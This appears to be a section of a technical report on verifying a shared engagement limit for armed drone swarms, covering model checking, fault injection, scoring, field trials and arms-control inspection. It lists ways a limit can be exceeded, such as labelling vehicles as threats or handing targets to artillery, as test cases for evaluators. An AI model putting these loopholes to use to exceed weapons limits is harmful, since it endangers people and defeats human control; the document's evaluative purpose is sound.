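A *model checker* is a program that works through every state a system can reach. For a small fleet, the steps include granting a right, firing, losing or repeating a message, cutting a link, crashing, restarting and letting a lease lapse. The checker tries each step from the starting state, then every step that could follow, until it finds no new states. If a state breaks the invariant, the checker prints the steps that led to it.

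For example, a model checker run on a model with two groups and a limit of two engagements would find the lease error described earlier, in which the ledger reissues a right that a silent group has already used. The checker tries every combination of events in the model, including a lost report with a lapsed lease, which a tester might never think to try.

A ledger that refused every request would satisfy the invariant, so the evaluator also needs to test a second property, that a drone with a valid target eventually gets a right if the links work and rights remain. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) calls the first kind of property safety (something bad never happens) and the second liveness (something good eventually happens).

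Engineers already check related protocols this way. *HEAL* (2026) models crashed machines and lost messages to check a method for recovering copies of a database after failures. One check covered 138 million distinct states in 26 minutes on a 16-core workstation. *Designing Software with Complex Configurations* (2024) describes a protocol error that appeared in only some of the 16 distinct network layouts of up to four machines. An evaluator should therefore ask for a check of every partition, not just those the designer thought likely.

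The code that runs on the drones may differ from the model that was checked. According to *Compositional Model Checking of Consensus Protocols Specified in TLA+ via Interaction-Preserving Abstraction* (2022), the database company MongoDB uses its checked model to generate tests for its software and to check records of what the software did. A drone supplier could use its own model in the same way.

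### Injecting faults

The second test runs the force's actual software in simulation and breaks things while it runs:

- *Partitions.* Cut the links between groups, then inside a group, then in one direction only.
- *Lost nodes.* Crash the ledger copies one at a time and all together, then restart them.
- *Clock error.* Make clocks run fast or slow, up to the lease's allowance and then beyond it.
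- *Duplicate messages.* Deliver grants, transfers and reports twice, or long after they were sent.

The same simulation should include decoys, forged messages and a captured drone that holds a ledger copy.

Jepsen, which tests databases by running them under such faults, has repeatedly found that products fell short of their advertised guarantees. MariaDB Galera Cluster, which keeps several copies of a database, was advertised as having "no lost transactions". Kingsbury (2026), in *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, tested it on three machines and found that, under the recommended settings, it lost confirmed transactions when all three crashed at about the same time. Safer settings made this much rarer, but crashes combined with partitions still erased confirmed data once every few hours of testing. Some updates overwrote others even when nothing had failed. A ledger that lost the record of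 an engagement would free a right that a drone had already used.

The other faults have also exposed errors. In *NATS 2.12.1*, Kingsbury (2025) found that a crash on one machine, combined with network delays, could make a messaging system lose confirmed data, partly because the system saved data to disk every two minutes instead of before confirming it. Jepsen's other tests found a database that corrupted data when clocks disagreed, and a program that submitted the same transaction several times when it retried. In etcd, a widely used coordination store, basic reads and writes passed, but locks could not guarantee that only one holder had a lock at a time.

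Kingsbury writes that such tests can prove the presence of bugs but not their absence. If 300 independent runs produce no overshoot, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs.

The evaluator should also ask whether the simulator ran the robots' own code. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a swarm that the American contractor Northrop Grumman built for a Pentagon research programme. The project's detailed simulator ran the robots' own code but could handle only about ten robots per computer. A simpler one ran more than a hundred on one computer but only imitated the robots' behaviour. A sixty-drone result from the simpler kind provides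 almost no evidence about errors in the code.

### Scoring a run

Four measures describe how well a limit worked in a run. Suppose jamming cuts C off after two engagements. C meets no more targets until its lease has ended. At 12:27 it has to refuse three valid targets, and its four remaining rights go unused. B uses its six rights and requests two more, but A has already drawn the whole reserve. The ledger sends A's last seven rights twice, and a software error makes A add them both times. A therefore makes 25 engagements instead of 18, and the force makes 33 in total. The thirtieth engagement comes at 12:31 and the last at 12:34.

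| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | Engagements made − limit (zero if negative) | 33 − 30 = 3 |
| Share of budget stranded | Rights unused because their holder was lost, cut off or idle ÷ limit | 4 ÷ 30 = 13% |
| Legitimate actions refused | Valid requests refused before the limit was reached ÷ all valid requests before then | 5 ÷ 35 = 14% |
| Time to stop | Time of last engagement − time the limit was reached | 12:34 − 12:31 = 3 minutes |

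Any overshoot should mean rejection, because the system exists only to enforce the limit. The commander should decide what levels of the second and third measures are acceptable before seeing the results. Time to stop helps identify the cause of an overshoot. If drones count engagements after they happen, the time will be close to the reporting delay, whereas surplus rights can let a force continue for much longer.

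An evaluator who measures only overshoot can miss a fault. A made seven engagements without a valid right, but the overshoot was only three because C left four rights unused. If B had also left three unused, the total would have been exactly 30 and the overshoot zero. The evaluator should therefore also count engagements made without a valid right, and reject the system if there are any.

### A planner that looks for the largest total

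The third test measures how much the rules allow when nothing fails. The evaluator replaces the force's planner with a search program that only tries to maximize total effect, using any drone, order of attack or target label the rules permit. The evaluator then divides the largest total the program finds by the intended limit. The ratio should be 1.

A cap of two per drone, with no shared budget, would give a ratio of 4. Adding a separate self-defence allowance of five per group to the budget of 30 would give 1.5, because the program could label vehicles as threats and use the allowance against them. The limit could also fail if the software counts release commands and a drone can drop both munitions on one command, since 30 commands could then release 60 munitions at up to 60 vehicles. The evaluator should also count the vehicles hit by any weapon, which would expose a planner that passes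 targets to artillery whose strikes don't count toward the limit.

Jepsen found that functions in the database Datomic could each preserve a rule on their own but break it when one transaction combined them. Refills, transfers, replacements and mergers therefore need testing in combination. A search that stops at 30 is reassuring only if it was thorough, because a better program might find a route it missed.

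### What field trials have shown

The largest public trials were part of OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. OFFSET ended with an exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in which two teams each sent a swarm of small air and ground robots into a mock town. One operator on the Northrop Grumman team controlled 174 vehicles at once, although a commander, a health engineer, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff also took part.

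Communications caused trouble in both designs. Taranta and colleagues began with ordinary Wi-Fi and found large dead zones among the concrete buildings. They switched to radios that relay one another's messages, but beyond a few tens of robots the standard software lost so much data that the network became practically unusable, and they had to write their own messaging software. Their tasking software remained a single point of failure, much as a single ledger would be.

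The other team, CCAST, used a mobile-phone network that needed a direct line of sight to its base station. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, report that the team planned for at least 250 vehicles but brought 183. In the session they analysed, the team set out 91 vehicles and deployed 74. Brown and Adams chose that session partly because the network had no outages, so it is a poor guide to behaviour under jamming. A simulation predicted fairly well when vehicles would block one another's paths (a correlation of 0.82), but it predicted many blockages at one building where the real exercise had none. The exercise's simulated enemy defences had knocked out the real drones there, and the simulation did not include those defences.

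The operator's workload matters because a human has to approve refills. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, found that CCAST's commander frequently crossed the threshold for overload but still completed the missions. The overload lasted a few minutes at a time, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. In that time a commander could approve several refills badly, and completing the missions does not show that the commander could have judged a refill request properly.

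Sudden changes in numbers may make this harder. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of simulated swarms and asked which colour of drone had vanished. When the swarm grew by eight or more between clips, accuracy tended to be lower than when its size stayed the same. The participants were online volunteers doing a simple task, so the result is only suggestive. But a group of twenty drones reappearing when jamming ends would be a larger jump than any in the study. The evaluator should send the officer refill requests at that moment, including some that the officer ought to refuse.

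Newer public trials are smaller. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, reported in September 2026 that the army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones. Mediafax's *Noul război* describes a June trial by Britain, the United States and Australia with up to six drones at once. It also reports Lockheed Martin's claim that its defensive swarm held formation when some drones temporarily lost their connection. None of these accounts mentions a shared limit on engagements.

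Trials can also be dangerous. In a 2025 US Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it while officials tried to fix a software fault, The Japan Times (2025) reported. An earlier test stopped after an uncrewed vessel flipped a support boat, whose captain had to be rescued (DefenseScoop, *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). A trial of a limit should therefore use simulated weapons. OFFSET's robots carried Bluetooth transmitters instead of weapons, and the organisers' own software logged what the robots detected. A similar system could count engagements independently of the force's ledger. Finding a test site may be harder, since most commercial firms lack sites with realistic battlefield conditions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*).

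### Why ten drones are not enough

A trial with ten drones cannot break a limit of 30, because they carry only 20 munitions between them. The evaluator would have to lower the limit to five to keep the same proportion, and a pass would still not show whether the limit holds with 60 drones.

Jamming can split ten drones in 115,975 ways into groups that cannot reach one another, counting the case where all stay connected. For sixty drones, the number is about 10^60, so no trial can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Some faults also appear only in large groups, as with the messaging software that failed beyond a few tens of robots. *Scalability Bugs: When 100-Node Testing is Not Enough*, by Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, describes errors in large computing systems that typically stay hidden in small and medium-sized deployments.

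Model checking also slows sharply as the number of members grows. In *Designing Software with Complex Configurations*, checking all networks of up to four machines took seconds, but going up to five took about 13 minutes. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports that a standard checker could handle a consensus protocol with up to 20 members, but not the 125 used in practice. A different method proved the same property for every number of members in two seconds. That proof covers only one round of voting, and extending it to several rounds was still an open problem.

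Designers can make testing easier by keeping the number of parts that must agree small. No matter how many drones fly, a force ledger with three groups has four parties, and a group ledger has five copies. A checker can cover both ledgers as long as the drones can only request rights, fire and report. The evaluator still needs a trial with all sixty drones, plus replacements, to test the radios and the code.

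### Reconciling the logs

In a simulation, the evaluator knows that the force made 33 engagements, but after real use somebody has to work out the number. In the invented run, the ledger would show only 26, because A's seven extra engagements used copies of rights already marked as spent, and the ledger did not count the repeated reports.

Counting munitions gives a better answer. Sixty drones took off with two munitions each. Suppose 57 return with 81 left in total. Those 57 took off with 114, so they used 33, which already exceeds the limit. The three missing drones could have used up to six more, so the fleet used between 33 and 39. This assumes that each engagement uses one munition and that a crew counts the remaining munitions before anyone reloads.

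Each log entry should name the drone, its group, the right it used and the time. Brown and Adams found that the two OFFSET teams' shared data was hard to separate in the logs, because nobody had told the teams beforehand that their swarms would operate together. Two allied forces under one joint limit could have the same problem. If the ledger doesn't match the munitions, the limit should stay closed until someone explains the difference.

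### What another state can check

A force's own evaluator can open its ledger and read its code, but another state usually can't. A drone that obeys a limit of 30 looks the same as one with no limit. Lawfare contrasts this with nuclear programmes, where rows of centrifuges can reveal a violation, whereas autonomy is mostly software. An inspection would also go out of date quickly, since Taranta and colleagues could update the software on 50 vehicles in 5 to 15 minutes. To verify a fleet-level limit, inspectors would need to see the ledger and every planner as well as the drones.

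Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, notes the common objections that states would never allow such intrusive inspections and that code can be hard to read or deliberately obscured. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes narrower inspections of "verification zones", the subsystems that AI must not control, such as those that govern the use of force. For an engagement budget, the zone could be the code that releases a weapon only when the drone holds a valid right. Inspecting only that code would protect most of a state's secrets, but inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the same code was running in battle.

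Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes secure records to help prove that humans controlled attacks by armed uncrewed vehicles. A state could use similar records to show that it kept to an action budget. It would publish a digital fingerprint of each mission's log straight away and show the log to inspectors only if there was a dispute. A matching fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the log since, but not that the log was complete. An opponent who counted 45 wrecks against 30 logged engagements would have grounds to complain, though artillery might have caused the difference.

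A force's behaviour is only weak evidence that a fleet-level limit holds. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) argues that even in the narrow exceptions to a ban, a system should wait for a human decision whenever there is time for one. An opponent might notice a force pausing after its thirtieth engagement, but a force that had run out of munitions would also pause.

An unverified limit would not be unusual. Uppsala University (2026) finds that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a fragile choice. Two states that want to check each other's compliance would do better to limit something visible, such as the number of armed drones at a base or the munitions each type can carry, and to treat the fleet's shared action budget as each side's own safeguard.
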